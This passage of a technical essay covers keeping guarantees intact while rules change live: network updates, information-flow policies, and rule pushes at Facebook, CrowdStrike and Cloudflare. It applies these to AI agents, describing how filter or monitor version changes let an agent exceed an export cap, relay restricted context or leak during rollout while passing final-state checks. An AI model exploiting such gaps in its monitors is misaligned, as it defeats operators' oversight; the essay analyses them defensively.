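The length of the wait in step 3 is an estimate. The 2011 paper sets it at the longest time a packet could take to cross the network, including time in queues, and suggests allowing several seconds or even minutes to be safe. Sukapuram and Barua (2015), in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, point out that the method doesn't specify how to detect when the last old packet has gone. If the program deletes the old rules too soon, no rule will match a late packet stamped 1, and the switch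 will apply its default, which may fail open or fail closed.

### The preservation theorem

Per-packet consistency is useful because it preserves every rule about packets' paths that the old and new versions both satisfy. The operator doesn't have to list those rules or even know them.

A configuration is a complete set of rules for all the switches. A packet's trace is the list of places it visits, together with its contents at each one. $T(C)$ is the set of traces that packets can produce while configuration $C$ stays fixed. A path property $P$ is a set of permitted traces. Examples include access control, freedom from loops, and a requirement that web traffic pass through a particular inspection device.

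An update from $C_1$ to $C_2$ is per-packet consistent if, for every trace $t$ that a packet produces during the update,

$$t \sim t' \quad \text{for some } t' \in T(C_1) \cup T(C_2),$$

where $\sim$ means "the same apart from the version stamp". The theorem says that if $P$ takes no account of the stamp, and both $T(C_1) \subseteq P$ and $T(C_2) \subseteq P$, then every trace produced during the update is in $P$ as well.

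The proof starts with any trace $t$ from the update. It matches some $t'$ that one of the two configurations could have produced alone. Both configurations satisfy $P$, so $t'$ is in $P$. Since $P$ ignores the stamp, $t$ is in $P$ too.

The four steps are per-packet consistent. Installing the new rules changes no trace, because no packet is stamped 2 yet. Each packet enters at the edge only once, so it gets one stamp and follows one version of the rules from there on. Deleting the old rules changes no trace either, provided the packets that need them have left the network.

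Conversely, an update that preserves every path property the two configurations share must be per-packet consistent. One of those properties is that $C_1$ or $C_2$ could have produced the trace, and an update that preserves it is per-packet consistent by definition. Reitblatt and colleagues checked their main theorems with Coq, a program that verifies proofs.

During an update, each of $n$ switches may or may not have changed yet, so the network can be in up to $2^n$ states. The theorem lets the operator verify only the first and the last. An existing verification tool took less than a second for networks with tens of switches and hundreds of rules, but over an hour for networks with hundreds of switches and hundreds of thousands of rules.

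The theorem covers only properties that both versions guarantee, which is a serious limitation when the update is meant to fix a hole in the old rules. Packets stamped 1 can still use the hole until they leave the network. The exposure is small when packets cross the network in a fraction of a second, but much larger for anything that stays on the old version for hours.

### The memory cost, and updating in order instead

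A switch has to store both the old and new rules until the old ones are removed. Reitblatt and colleagues measured this overhead on simulated networks of 48 switches and 192 hosts. The worst-affected switch needed between 80% and 100% more rules than the larger of the two configurations. They reduced the overhead by giving new version numbers only to paths that were changing. In one routing test, it fell from 100% to 10%. It stayed at 100% in some tests of multicast, which sends the same data to many receivers along a shared tree, because a change to the tree altered almost every path. An operator can also split an update by destination and duplicate only a few rules at a time, but *Survey of Consistent Software-Defined Network Updates* (2016) still counts switch memory as a fundamental limitation of the method.

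Without stamps, the alternative is to update the switches in a careful order. In *Two Rounds Are Already Hard for Loop-Free Updates of Routing Trees*, Foerster (2026) studied the simplest version of this problem, in which every router has one old and one new next hop towards a single destination. The operator updates the routers in rounds. Routers in the same round may finish in any order, and no loop may form at any point. Foerster proved that deciding whether two rounds are enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem stays NP-complete even if the operator already has a safe three-round plan.

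A safe order also gives a weaker guarantee than stamping. Suppose routers $a$ and $b$ both send traffic to $d$. Under the old rules, $a$ forwards to $b$, which forwards to $d$. Under the new rules, $b$ forwards to $a$, which forwards to $d$. If $b$ changes first, packets bounce between the two. If $a$ changes first, the rules never contain a loop at any instant. But a packet can leave $a$ for $b$ just before $a$ changes and reach $b$ after $b$ has also changed. Router $b$ then sends it back to $a$, which forwards it to $d$. The packet has visited $a$ twice, which could not have happened under either set of rules alone. Foerster's condition deliberately covers only the rules at each instant, not the path of a packet that travels while they change. Stamping, or letting packets drain between the two changes, would prevent the problem in this example.

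### Packets that belong together

Some guarantees involve more than one packet. In another of Reitblatt and colleagues' examples, a switch divides connections between servers A and B according to the first bit of the client's address. The operator adds servers C and D and starts using the first two bits, so a client whose address begins with 11 moves from B to D. If this happens mid-connection, D receives packets from a connection it has no record of, and the connection breaks even though every packet correctly followed a single version of the rules.

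Per-flow consistency prevents this by handling every packet in a flow with the same version of the rules. A flow is a series of related packets that enter at the same point with no gap longer than a set number of seconds. The central program leaves the old rules on the edge switches, gives them priority over the new ones, and sets a timeout. When no packet has matched an old rule within the timeout, that rule expires and the new rules apply.

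New connections can also match the old rule, and each one restarts the rule's timer, so on a busy server the rule may never expire even though every connection ends. Narrower rules expire sooner because each covers less traffic, but they take up more memory. Reitblatt and colleagues also propose switches that create a separate rule for each active connection, and servers that report which connections are still open. Either method would let new connections use the new rules at once, but both needed features that OpenFlow, the standard interface to such switches, did not yet have.

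None of these methods can drain a connection that never ends, so the operator has to cut it off or keep its old rules for as long as it lasts. An operator who pins an agent's session to one version of a filter or monitor faces the same choice if the session never ends.

The preservation theorem does not cover congestion, quality of service or the order in which packets arrive, because a path property applies to each trace separately. Suppose a link can carry 10 gigabits per second. The old rules send a stream of 6 gigabits per second over it, and the new rules move that stream elsewhere and send a different stream over the link at the same rate. During the changeover, old packets from the first stream and new packets from the second may share the link. The load would then be 12 gigabits per second, and some packets would be lost even though each one took a permitted path. Per-flow consistency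 would keep the packets of each stream together, but it wouldn't stop the two streams from overlapping.

The export cap from the first section fails for a similar reason. Exactly one version of the filter handled each request, but the agent still got 190 records. If the operator had treated the whole session as one flow and kept it on the old version, the total would have stopped at 100.

### AI agents that operate networks

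Language-model agents can now propose network changes and, in some systems, carry them out. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of such agents, argue that a network change should be a protocol with several stages, and not a single call to a tool. If $x_t$ is the state of the network at time $t$ and the rollout lasts until $T$, they require

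$$\forall t \in [0,T]: \ \mathcal{I}(x_t) = 1,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ equals 1 when every required property holds, such as isolation between two parts of the network or freedom from loops. A correct final state is therefore not enough. This is the right demand to make of an agent, but read literally it is weaker than per-packet consistency. It applies to the rules at each instant, so it would not catch the packet that visited router $a$ twice.

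Human operators find even this weaker requirement hard to meet. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (Wang, Zhang and Mahajan, 2026) describes a company that wanted to change how the routers of two data centres exchanged routes. In simplified form, the job involves removing four sessions between routers and adding two, but planning it took experienced operators a month. Their first plan would have sent some traffic on a long detour partway through the change, and their revised plan only reduced how long the detour would last.

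Wang and colleagues built a planner, Smoothie, that found a safe order in which the sessions causing the detour are removed before the new ones are added. It represents each update as a variable that is true once the update is in place, works out which combinations of updates are safe, and searches for a way to get from no updates to all of them through safe combinations only. It puts several updates in the same step only if every order of applying them is safe. In tests, it compressed up to thousands of updates into at most three steps and finished most planning tasks in under an hour. But it considers only the state the network settles into after each update, so a plan may still allow brief faults while the routers adjust.

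Tests of network agents often check only the final result. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure networks, scores the network's final behaviour. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) also describes hidden checks on the final state, along with a check that rejects stale evidence about whether a change worked. An agent that updated the entry switch before F2 could pass a final-state test even though it let guests' SSH traffic out between the two updates.

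Catching that mistake requires checks during the change. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (2026) notes that static analysis of configurations cannot diagnose transient faults, and suggests giving agents live routing tables and packet traces. It also proposes checking each edit against known requirements before the agent applies it. These safeguards have had little testing together. Bilal and colleagues examined 13 operational systems built on language models, five of which could propose changes or carry out limited ones. They found no evaluation of these systems that covered the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back.

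## Changing an information-flow policy while a program runs

A version stamp keeps a packet under one set of rules because the packet crosses the network once and then leaves. Data inside a program lasts longer, so the program can copy a value before a rule change and pass the copy on afterwards. The value can then end up somewhere that neither the old rules nor the new ones allow.

An information-flow policy is a set of rules on who may learn what. It goes further than access control, which governs who may open a file, because it also covers copies of the file and anything a program works out from it. Its usual formal guarantee is noninterference: if information may not flow from an input to an output, then changing the input never changes the output. For a program with some secret inputs and some public ones,

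$$m_1 =_{\text{public}} m_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{out}(m_1) = \text{out}(m_2),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are initial memories with the same public inputs, and $\text{out}(m)$ is everything the program outputs publicly when it starts from $m$. Noninterference also rules out indirect leaks. Suppose a program sets a public variable to true if a secret is true, and to false otherwise. It never copies the secret, but anyone who reads the public variable learns it.

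This definition assumes that the policy stays the same for the whole run. Researchers have proposed many other definitions for policies that change partway through, and these differ on which programs count as secure.

### How a secret gets from A to C

Suppose three people, A, B and C, have the variables $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the same program. Only $a$ holds a secret at the start.

| Step | Rule in force | What happens |
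|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 1: A's information may flow to B | The program copies $a$ to $b$ |
| 2 | | The operator replaces version 1 with version 2 |
| 3 | Version 2: B's information may flow to C | The program copies $b$ to $c$ |

C now has A's secret, although neither version lets information flow from A to C. Each copy followed the version in force at the time, just as each packet does under per-packet consistency. In the classic form of these policies, permissions chain together, so a single version with both rules would also have to let A's information reach C, and its author would have to allow that flow explicitly. When the rules are split between two versions, neither version states the combined flow.

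*Managing Policy Updates in Security-Typed Languages* (Swamy, Hicks and colleagues, 2006) gives a medical example of what it calls a transitive flow. Pat is a patient at a clinic, so Pat's doctors include the clinic's staff, and a program copies Pat's symptoms into the clinic's record. Pat then leaves, and the program removes the staff from the list of Pat's doctors. Later a new doctor, DrPhil, joins the clinic. The program checks whether DrPhil may read the clinic's record, finds that he may, and gives him a copy. DrPhil now has Pat's symptoms, though he was never Pat's doctor.

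The same thing could happen with an AI agent whose context, the text it is working from, plays the part of the clinic's record. Suppose the first version of a filter lets the agent read customer complaints but not send email, and the second lets it email suppliers but no longer read complaints. An agent that read a complaint before the change can quote it to a supplier afterwards. (Several agents could also do this between them, by combining fragments that each was allowed to pass on.)

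### Transactions in Rx

Swamy and colleagues designed a programming language, Rx, in which a program can change its own information-flow policy as it runs. Every variable has a label, and the label is a role such as "clinic staff", which stands for a set of people. When someone joins the staff, they gain access to every variable with that label, and nobody has to relabel the data. Information may flow from a variable with role $\rho_1$ to one with role $\rho_2$ only if everyone who can read the second can already read the first:

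$$\rho_1 \sqsubseteq \rho_2 \iff \text{members}(\rho_2) \subseteq \text{members}(\rho_1).$$

At the start of the medical example, the clinic's staff are DrAlice and DrBob. Both are on Pat's list of doctors, along with DrSue, a family doctor, so the program may copy Pat's symptoms into the clinic's record. After Pat leaves, only DrSue is on the list, so the same copy would fail the check.

A program can run this check just before it copies something, but the policy may still change between the check and the copy. Suppose a program confirms that a doctor works at a clinic and then shows the doctor a patient's record. If the doctor resigns between the check and the display, the program shows the record to someone who no longer works there. A resignation just after the display doesn't cause this problem, because the program was still allowed to show the record when it did. However, a change after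 the whole operation can still cause a leak, since the A-to-C leak needs only a change of that kind.

Rx deals with both problems through transactions. The programmer marks a block of code $S$ and lists the policy assumptions $Q$ that it depends on. While the block runs, Rx keeps a log of every change to memory. If a policy update within the block makes an assumption false, Rx restores memory to its state before the block began. The policy update stays in force, since reversing it would give back a permission that someone had just withdrawn.

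In the medical example, the programmer would put the whole sequence in one transaction, on the assumption that the clinic's staff may read Pat's health records. When Pat leaves, the assumption no longer holds, and Rx removes the symptoms from the clinic's record. DrPhil can then join the clinic and read the record without learning Pat's symptoms. If DrPhil joins while Pat is still a patient, he becomes one of Pat's doctors, so the assumption still holds and Rx has nothing to undo.

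Rolling back memory cannot recall an email or erase what a doctor has read on a screen. Rolling back a longer transaction also discards more work. A transaction spanning an agent's whole session would protect all of it, but a single policy change could then undo hours of work unrelated to the withdrawn permission.

A policy change can itself also leak information. In another of Swamy and colleagues' examples, a program adds DrBob to Pat's doctors only if Pat has HIV, so anyone who sees DrBob's name on the list learns the diagnosis. Rx therefore treats the policy as data, with its own rules on who may see each role and whose decisions may alter it. Before the program runs, Rx's type checker rejects the HIV example if anyone who may not know the diagnosis can see the list of doctors.

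### A guarantee that starts again

Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015), in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies*, found that Rx's formal guarantee does not rule out the leak that its transactions were meant to prevent.

Rx guarantees noninterference until a policy change lets an observer see more, then restarts the guarantee from that point. Each time, it compares only memories that look the same to the observer under the new policy. In the example with A, B and C, version 2 lets C see $b$, so the comparison after the change covers only memories with the same value of $b$. Copying $b$ to $c$ then gives C the same result in every case, and the program passes. The definition does not depend on how the value got into $b$. The export filter in the first section failed similarly when its new version started counting from zero.

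The protection therefore depends on the programmer putting the right code inside a transaction. If the programmer forgets, the program will leak A's secret and still meet the formal definition of security.

Three of the same researchers worked on an earlier design in 2005 that delays each policy change until no running code depends on the permissions it would remove. This prevents a change from coming between a check and the copy that relies on it. But as Broberg and colleagues point out, the design still allows flows like the one from A to C. At step 2, the first copy is finished and the next has not begun, so the program is idle and the change goes ahead.

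### Disagreements about what counts as a leak

Broberg and colleagues argue that no single definition of security suits every changing policy. They use the word facet for a kind of flow that some definitions accept and others reject. For each facet, they give two programs with essentially the same structure, one that seems safe and one that seems to leak.

| Facet | A case that seems safe | A case that seems to leak |
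|---|---|---|
| Flow through time | A program cleans a web user's input in two stages, with a policy change between them, and stores it in a database | Pat's symptoms go to the clinic and then to DrPhil |
| Replay | The military receives an intelligence file, deletes it, and gets it again after the permission has ended | A shop logs a card number, clears the log, and logs the number again after the permission has ended |
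| Direct release | An app had permission to read some data, and a program sends it the data after the permission has ended | A screen had permission to show a salary but never did, and a program shows it after the permission has ended |
| Whitelisting | A program publishes an encrypted secret, and later publishes the key | A report gives the average of two salaries, and later gives one of them |

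The important difference between the flow-through-time cases is whether the middle step changes the data. Cleaning removes whatever made the user's input dangerous, but the clinic's record keeps Pat's symptoms unchanged. A policy that only lists who may pass information to whom does not record this difference, so an operator has to specify whether the step changes the data.

Direct release depends on what the observer could do while the permission lasted. An app running alongside the program could already have read the data, so sending it later reveals nothing new, but a person looking at a screen learns only what the screen shows.

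Information that is no longer permitted can leak through pieces that are each permitted. Suppose a report gives the average of Bob's and Carla's salaries as 50,000, with permission from both, and Carla then withdraws hers. If the program now also reports Bob's salary of 45,000, anyone can work out that Carla earns 55,000. A definition that treats the policy as a whitelist accepts this because Bob's permission covers his own salary. Treating the policy as a blacklist would rule it out, since the new figure reveals something about Carla. All nine definitions that Broberg and colleagues compared use whitelists.

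The nine definitions differ more on flows through time. Five allow them, one forbids them, and one can be set to do either. The question does not apply to the other two. Broberg and colleagues also note that the choice was rarely made explicit. An engineer who adopts a published definition may therefore allow the leak from A to C without realising it.

One way to settle the question is to decide whether the policy limits what an observer learns about the program's current memory or its initial memory. In the first case, C learns only the current value of $b$, which version 2 allows. In the second, C learns the original value of $a$, which neither version allows. The second is better for withdrawn permissions on private data because it keeps track of where the data came from.

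Eggert and van der Meyden (2018), in *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited*, found a related disagreement in a different formal model. They defined the meaning of a changing policy in two ways, one based on the flows it permits and the other on the flows it prohibits, and showed that the same system can satisfy the policy under one definition and violate it under the other. The two definitions agree exactly when the policy is "local", which is a condition on what each participant may know about the policy's current state.

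### Information already released

Withdrawing a permission cannot make anyone forget what they have learned. *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (van Delft, Hunt and Sands, 2015) explains the problem this causes for formal definitions in terms of an observer's knowledge.

Let $K(t)$ be the set of initial memories that could have produced the outputs $t$ that the observer has seen so far. The set shrinks as the observer learns more, and it never grows back. Under a simple definition that requires $K(t)$ to stay as large as the current policy demands, an output that was allowed at the time would violate the policy as soon as someone withdrew the permission, so nobody could safely use a permission that might later end.

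The solution is to limit only what each new output $v$ adds:

$$K(t \cdot v) \supseteq K(t) \cap \{\sigma' : \sigma' \equiv \sigma\}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the actual initial memory, and $\sigma' \equiv \sigma$ means that the current policy does not let the observer tell $\sigma'$ from $\sigma$. The new output may rule out a memory only if earlier outputs already ruled it out or the current policy allows the observer to rule it out.

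This definition gives a strange result for the following short program.

```
allow x to flow to channel a
output x on a
withdraw the permission
repeat forever: output x on a
```

Suppose $x$ is 5. After the first output, an observer who remembers everything knows this, and $K$ contains only memories in which $x$ is 5. The later outputs add nothing to what this observer knows, so the program is secure. An observer who has forgotten the first output learns the value again from the second one, after the permission has ended, so the program is insecure for that observer.

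When a policy changes while a program runs, a system that withstands the strongest attacker may not withstand weaker ones, as the security researchers Aslan Askarov and Stephen Chong observed in 2012. Security engineers normally assume that it will, so they test against the strongest attacker they can imagine. Someone who starts reading the channel only after the change is in much the same position as the forgetful observer, and so is an AI agent whose context no longer contains the earlier output.

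The right verdict depends on why the operator withdrew the permission. Repeating an old answer to the same user does little harm if the operator wanted to stop new disclosures, but every repetition defeats the purpose if the operator wanted to remove the information from use.

Van Delft and colleagues also developed a way to analyse a program once and then check it against many policies. The analysis works out which of the program's initial values each output depends on. This result depends only on the code, so an operator with a new policy would need to repeat only the check. For the program with A, B and C, the analysis would record that C's output depends on A's original secret, and a check against version 2 would then fail. However, the analyst has to know roughly which policy will be in force at each point in the program. That is hard if an operator can replace the policy at any moment,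 unless the program itself checks which policy is in force.

### A proof that covers the change

In *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy*, Ching and Zhang (2026) let the programmer decide for each piece of data how to treat information the program has already released. They built the first type checker for dynamic release, a 2022 definition that covers several kinds of changing policy.

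The programmer labels each variable with its level of secrecy before and after some event, and marks the label as transient or persistent. Under a transient label, the program may not output the information again after permission ends. Ching and Zhang's example is a credit card number that a shop may use only until the payment is complete. Under a persistent label, the program may repeat what it has already released but may not reveal more. In their example, Alice can still use her notes from a library book after returning it, but she can no longer read the book.

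These options correspond to the two verdicts on the program that keeps outputting $x$. Let $[m]_{\neq p}$ be the set of memories that differ from the actual one, $m$, only in the data with label $p$. For each output, the set of memories that the observer still considers possible must include at least

$$[m]_{\neq p}\ \text{ if } p \text{ is transient,} \qquad [m]_{\neq p} \cap K(\text{earlier outputs})\ \text{ if } p \text{ is persistent.}$$

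With a transient label on $x$, the program is insecure. With a persistent one, it is secure.

To prevent leaks across a change, the type checker considers every possible future before it allows a copy. If $\sigma$ is the record of events so far, data with label $p$ may flow into a variable with label $q$ only if

$$\text{level}(p,\sigma') \sqsubseteq \text{level}(q,\sigma') \quad \text{for every continuation } \sigma' \text{ of } \sigma.$$

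A program must not copy a permanent secret into a variable that will later become public, even if the variable is still secret at the time.

In the example with A, B and C, this rule stops the leak by making the checker reject step 1, which copies $a$ to $b$. B may read both $a$ and $b$ before the change, but afterwards C may read $b$ and not $a$, so the copy could become less secret than the original. The programmer could instead label $b$ so that it becomes more secret when $a$ does, but the checker would then reject the copy from $b$ to $c$.

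Ching and Zhang proved that every program that passes the checker satisfies its stated policy in every run, except that it may still reveal something by failing to finish. The checker also prevents leaks like the one in the HIV example by rejecting programs in which the decision to trigger a policy event depends on a secret.

The system does some of its checking while the program runs. Each controlled output lists the events that must or must not have happened before it is allowed. If any condition is false, the command does nothing. In this respect the system fails closed, but it does so silently, so an overly strict condition could block a legitimate output without warning.

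The researchers built a prototype for the programming language Rust and used it to rewrite parts of two existing systems, about 1,700 lines in all. The first rewrite was based on known flaws in HotCRP, software that conferences use to manage peer review. An administrator previewing emails in HotCRP could trigger a password reminder and read another user's password. The new version keeps the password secret until it confirms that the person asking for it is its owner. The second rewrite was of Civitas, a voting system in which election authorities have to erase voters' credentials after delivering them.

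The checks added little to the running time. The median over 100 runs rose from 0.029 to 0.033 milliseconds (14%) for the conference system and from 5.694 to 5.736 milliseconds (less than 1%) for Civitas. Both programs produced the same outputs as before. These runs were short, though, and the record of events grows with every policy change and every controlled output, so the checks could add more time in a program that runs for months.

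The approach mainly burdens programmers, who have to write all the labels and conditions by hand. Ching and Zhang found this manageable in their case studies but expect it to be harder in large programs. The prototype does not yet support labels inside other labels, events that programmers define themselves, or functions that a program passes around as data.

The main limitation for an operator who needs to replace a policy quickly is that the labels must describe every possible change before the program starts. The proof covers planned changes, such as the end of a payment or the return of a book, but not a rule that an operator writes after discovering an unexpected weakness.

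The method would also be very restrictive for a language model. The checker lets a program release an output only if the program may release everything the output depends on. In a conventional program, most outputs depend on only a few variables, but anything a model writes may depend on all the text in its context. After reading one restricted file, an agent would have to treat everything it wrote as restricted for as long as the file or anything derived from it stayed in its context.

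## Live rule updates at Facebook, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Companies that fight spam, malware and bots write many of their rules in response to attacks that have just begun, and load them into filters that are already handling traffic. So they cannot describe every future rule change in advance, which Ching and Zhang's type checker requires.

Facebook's spam filter, Sigma, checks every interaction on the site, from a status update to a "like", against a set of rules for that type of interaction. Sigma has to answer before the action can take effect, and in 2015 it handled more than a million requests per second. According to *The Haxl Project at Facebook*, by Marlow, Coens and colleagues, engineers push new rules hundreds of times per day. *Fighting spam with Haskell*, a 2015 account by the Facebook engineer Simon Marlow, explains how they do this without stopping the filter.

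### How Sigma loads new rules

An engineer writes the new rule in the programming language Haskell and submits it to a shared repository. The repository accepts only code that passes Haskell's type checks, which catch many bugs before the code runs. Facebook then compiles the rules and sends them to every machine that runs Sigma.

Each running Sigma process loads the new code and keeps the old code in memory. New requests use the new code while requests already in progress finish on the old code. When the garbage collector, which reclaims unused memory, detects that no request is still using the old code, the process unloads it.

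Each request therefore follows one version of the rules from start to finish, as each packet does under per-packet consistency. But Sigma doesn't have to estimate the draining time, because the garbage collector detects when the last old request has finished.

Changing the rules puts very little state at risk. The rules are pure functions, so they cannot interfere with each other or keep hidden state between requests. They fetch data from databases and other services through a layer of C++ code that stays in place when the rules change. The Sigma process holds some lasting state, and Facebook is careful not to change the code associated with it while Sigma is running. Marlow notes that changing a running program is hard in general. Facebook avoids the hard part, moving a request to new code halfway through, because Sigma's requests are short.

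A request that never finished would keep the old code in memory indefinitely. Sigma terminates any request that uses too much memory, mainly to protect other requests on the machine, but this should also stop some runaway requests from delaying the removal of the old code.

None of this protects a guarantee that covers several requests. If a new version of a rule needed a new counter, a daily limit on how often an account may send the same link could reset, just as the export cap did. A spammer may also be able to resend a blocked message and reach a machine that hasn't received the new rule yet.

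### When a running component is safe to replace

The theory behind Sigma's method is older than Facebook. Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The evolving philosophers problem*, worked out when an operator can replace one component of a distributed system without leaving the others in an inconsistent state. In their model, components exchange information in transactions. One component starts each transaction, and every transaction ends within a bounded time. A component is quiescent when four conditions hold:

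- It has no unfinished transactions that it started itself.
- It will not start any new ones.
- It is not serving a transaction that another component started.
- No other component has started, or will start, a transaction that needs it.

A component that meets the first two conditions is passive. It must still answer requests, because other components may need its answers to finish their work. To meet the last two conditions, the operator must also make every other component passive if it could start a transaction that involves the one being replaced, directly or through others.

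Suppose a mail server uses a filter to check each message and then, separately, its attachment. Between the two checks the filter is idle but not quiescent, because the delivery still needs it. If the operator replaces the filter at that moment, the old version checks the message and the new one checks the attachment. The safe procedure is to stop the mail server from starting new deliveries, let the current ones finish and then replace the filter.

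The drawback is that all new mail has to wait. Almost everything in a system may depend on a safety filter, so making one quiescent could mean pausing most of the system. Sigma avoids the pause by running the old and new versions side by side. New requests go to the new code, so the old code becomes quiescent as soon as its current requests finish.

Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, proved that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a running program is valid. Roughly, a change is valid if the program is certain to reach, sooner or later, a state that the new version could have reached by running from its own start. In symbols, for a program with no random or outside inputs,

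$$\exists n:\ \text{step}_{\text{new}}^{\,n}(f(s)) \in \text{Reach}_{\text{new}},$$

where $s$ is the old version's state at the moment of change, $f$ translates it for the new version, $\text{step}_{\text{new}}^{\,n}$ runs the new version for $n$ steps, and $\text{Reach}_{\text{new}}$ is the set of states the new version can reach from its normal start.

A small construction shows why this is undecidable. For any program $M$, we can write a new version that sits idle with a flag set to 0. If it finds the flag set to 1, it runs $M$, and if $M$ finishes, it sets the flag back to 0 and returns to idling. From a normal start, the flag is never 1. But if the old version leaves the flag at 1 when the change happens, the new version returns to a normal state only if $M$ finishes. A procedure that could decide whether the program returns to a normal state after any given change could therefore also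 decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Engineers can still prove that particular changes are valid. Gupta and colleagues gave sufficient conditions for a valid change to a program in a procedural language, which organises code into functions that call each other. A common condition of this type is that none of the functions being replaced is running when the change happens.

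A valid change can still break a guarantee if the definition of the state leaves something out. In the export example from the first section, the new filter's counter starts at zero, which is a normal state for the filter. The change is therefore valid if the state includes only the filter's own memory, but invalid if it also includes the 90 records already exported. When a filter starts normally, its counter always equals the number of records exported. After the change, the counter stays 90 too low however long the filter runs.

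### CrowdStrike's detection rules, July 2024

Restricting frequent updates to data that an existing, well-tested program reads can make them safer. The security company CrowdStrike updated its detection rules this way. Its Falcon sensor runs on customers' computers, monitors them for signs of attack and can block malicious processes. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

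CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It distributed detection rules separately, as configuration data, without a staged release.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch introduced that February. Version 7.11 of the sensor added a template for rules about named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The template defined 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. This did no harm at first because every rule written from the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

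On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules from the template, one of which specified a value for field 21. When the sensor next evaluated activity on a named pipe, it looked up the 21st entry in a list of 20, read an invalid memory address, and crashed Windows.

Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor software | The build tools did not compare the number of fields in the definition with the number in the code |
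| Automated tests | All 12 test cases used a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test in March | The test rule matched any value |
| Four earlier releases of rules | The rules used a wildcard in field 21 |
| Validation of the July rules | The validator compared them with the definition, which also had 21 fields |
| The running sensor | It did not check the length of the list before reading from it |

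Microsoft's certification tests did not cover the July rules either, because they used the rules that were current when Microsoft certified the sensor. The validator came closest to catching the fault, but it compared the new rules with an incorrect description of the sensor. Running the rules on a real sensor would have revealed the problem immediately.

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024) reported continuing disruption at airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare providers. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. The sensor loads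 early when Windows starts, so a machine with the faulty file could crash again before it could fetch a good one. The number of connected Windows sensors did not return to about 99% of its pre-update level until July 29.

The filter crashed the system it was protecting, so it could not apply a fallback. Nothing could get through on a crashed machine, whether harmful or useful, so the failure does not fit neatly into the categories of failing open and failing closed. CrowdStrike stresses that the faulty file was configuration data and not code, but the distinction gave little protection because the data sent existing code down a path that nobody had tested.

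### Cloudflare's bot scores, November 2025

Cloudflare's network handles traffic between websites and their visitors. A machine learning model gives every request a bot score, which website owners can use to block automated visitors. The model depends on a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request it uses to tell bots from people. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network so the model could keep up with new attacks.

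On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions corrupted the file. As Cloudflare (2025) explained that day, the query that built the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name but did not specify which database to search. The query previously had access to only one database. The new permissions gave it access to a second with the same columns, so it began to return duplicates. The software normally used about 60 features and had set aside memory for at most 200, but the resulting file contained more than 200.

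Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old proxy, the software that processes each request, to a new one. The faulty file affected the two proxies differently, and other services failed in different ways.

| Component | What happened |
|---|---|
| New proxy | Returned an error page for any traffic that depended on the bot module |
| Old proxy | Processed requests without errors but gave every one a bot score of zero |
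| Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications | Refused most new logins, while existing sessions continued |
| Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human | Failed to load, so most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's dashboard |
| Email security | Delivered mail as usual but detected spam less accurately |

The new proxy failed closed, so it blocked traffic when the error occurred. The old proxy kept passing traffic but produced wrong bot scores, which caused customers who blocked bots to block large numbers of real visitors too. Customers on the old proxy whose rules did not use the score saw no effect.

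The regular updates also made the fault harder to diagnose. Cloudflare was applying the permission change gradually across its database servers, and each five-minute run produced a good or a bad file depending on which server handled the query, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down at the same time.

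Customers' traffic began to fail at 11:28 UTC. At 13:05 the engineers reduced the effect on Access by sending its traffic through an earlier version of the proxy. They stopped the production of new files at 14:24. By 14:30 they had installed an old file that worked, and most traffic was flowing again. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

The proxy did check the number of features, but the code that made the check had no way to handle a failure, so it crashed when the check failed. Cloudflare had also trusted the file because its own systems had produced it. One of the first fixes it planned was to check such files as strictly as data from users.

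### The firewall change of December 5

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare caused another outage while responding to a serious vulnerability that researchers had disclosed in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory while it looked for attacks, and the company wanted to raise that limit to 1 megabyte to protect more sites.

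It released this change gradually. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. The kill switch used a separate system that reached every server within seconds.

According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers had used the kill switch many times, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule. A bug that had been in the code for years then made the proxy crash when it tried to read the results the rule would have produced.

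The outage began at 08:47 UTC and lasted 25 minutes, until Cloudflare reversed the change. It affected customers who used both the old proxy and Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare served. The change to a testing tool made the proxy fail closed, so nearly all requests to their sites returned an error.

The new proxy, written in Rust, did not have this bug. Cloudflare notes that languages with strong type systems prevent this sort of error. But it was the new proxy that crashed in November, because the programmer had written the code to assume that a possible error could not occur. Similarly, Haskell stopped faulty rules from crashing Facebook's Sigma, but for a time a bug in Haskell's garbage collector crashed Sigma processes every few hours.

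### What the companies changed

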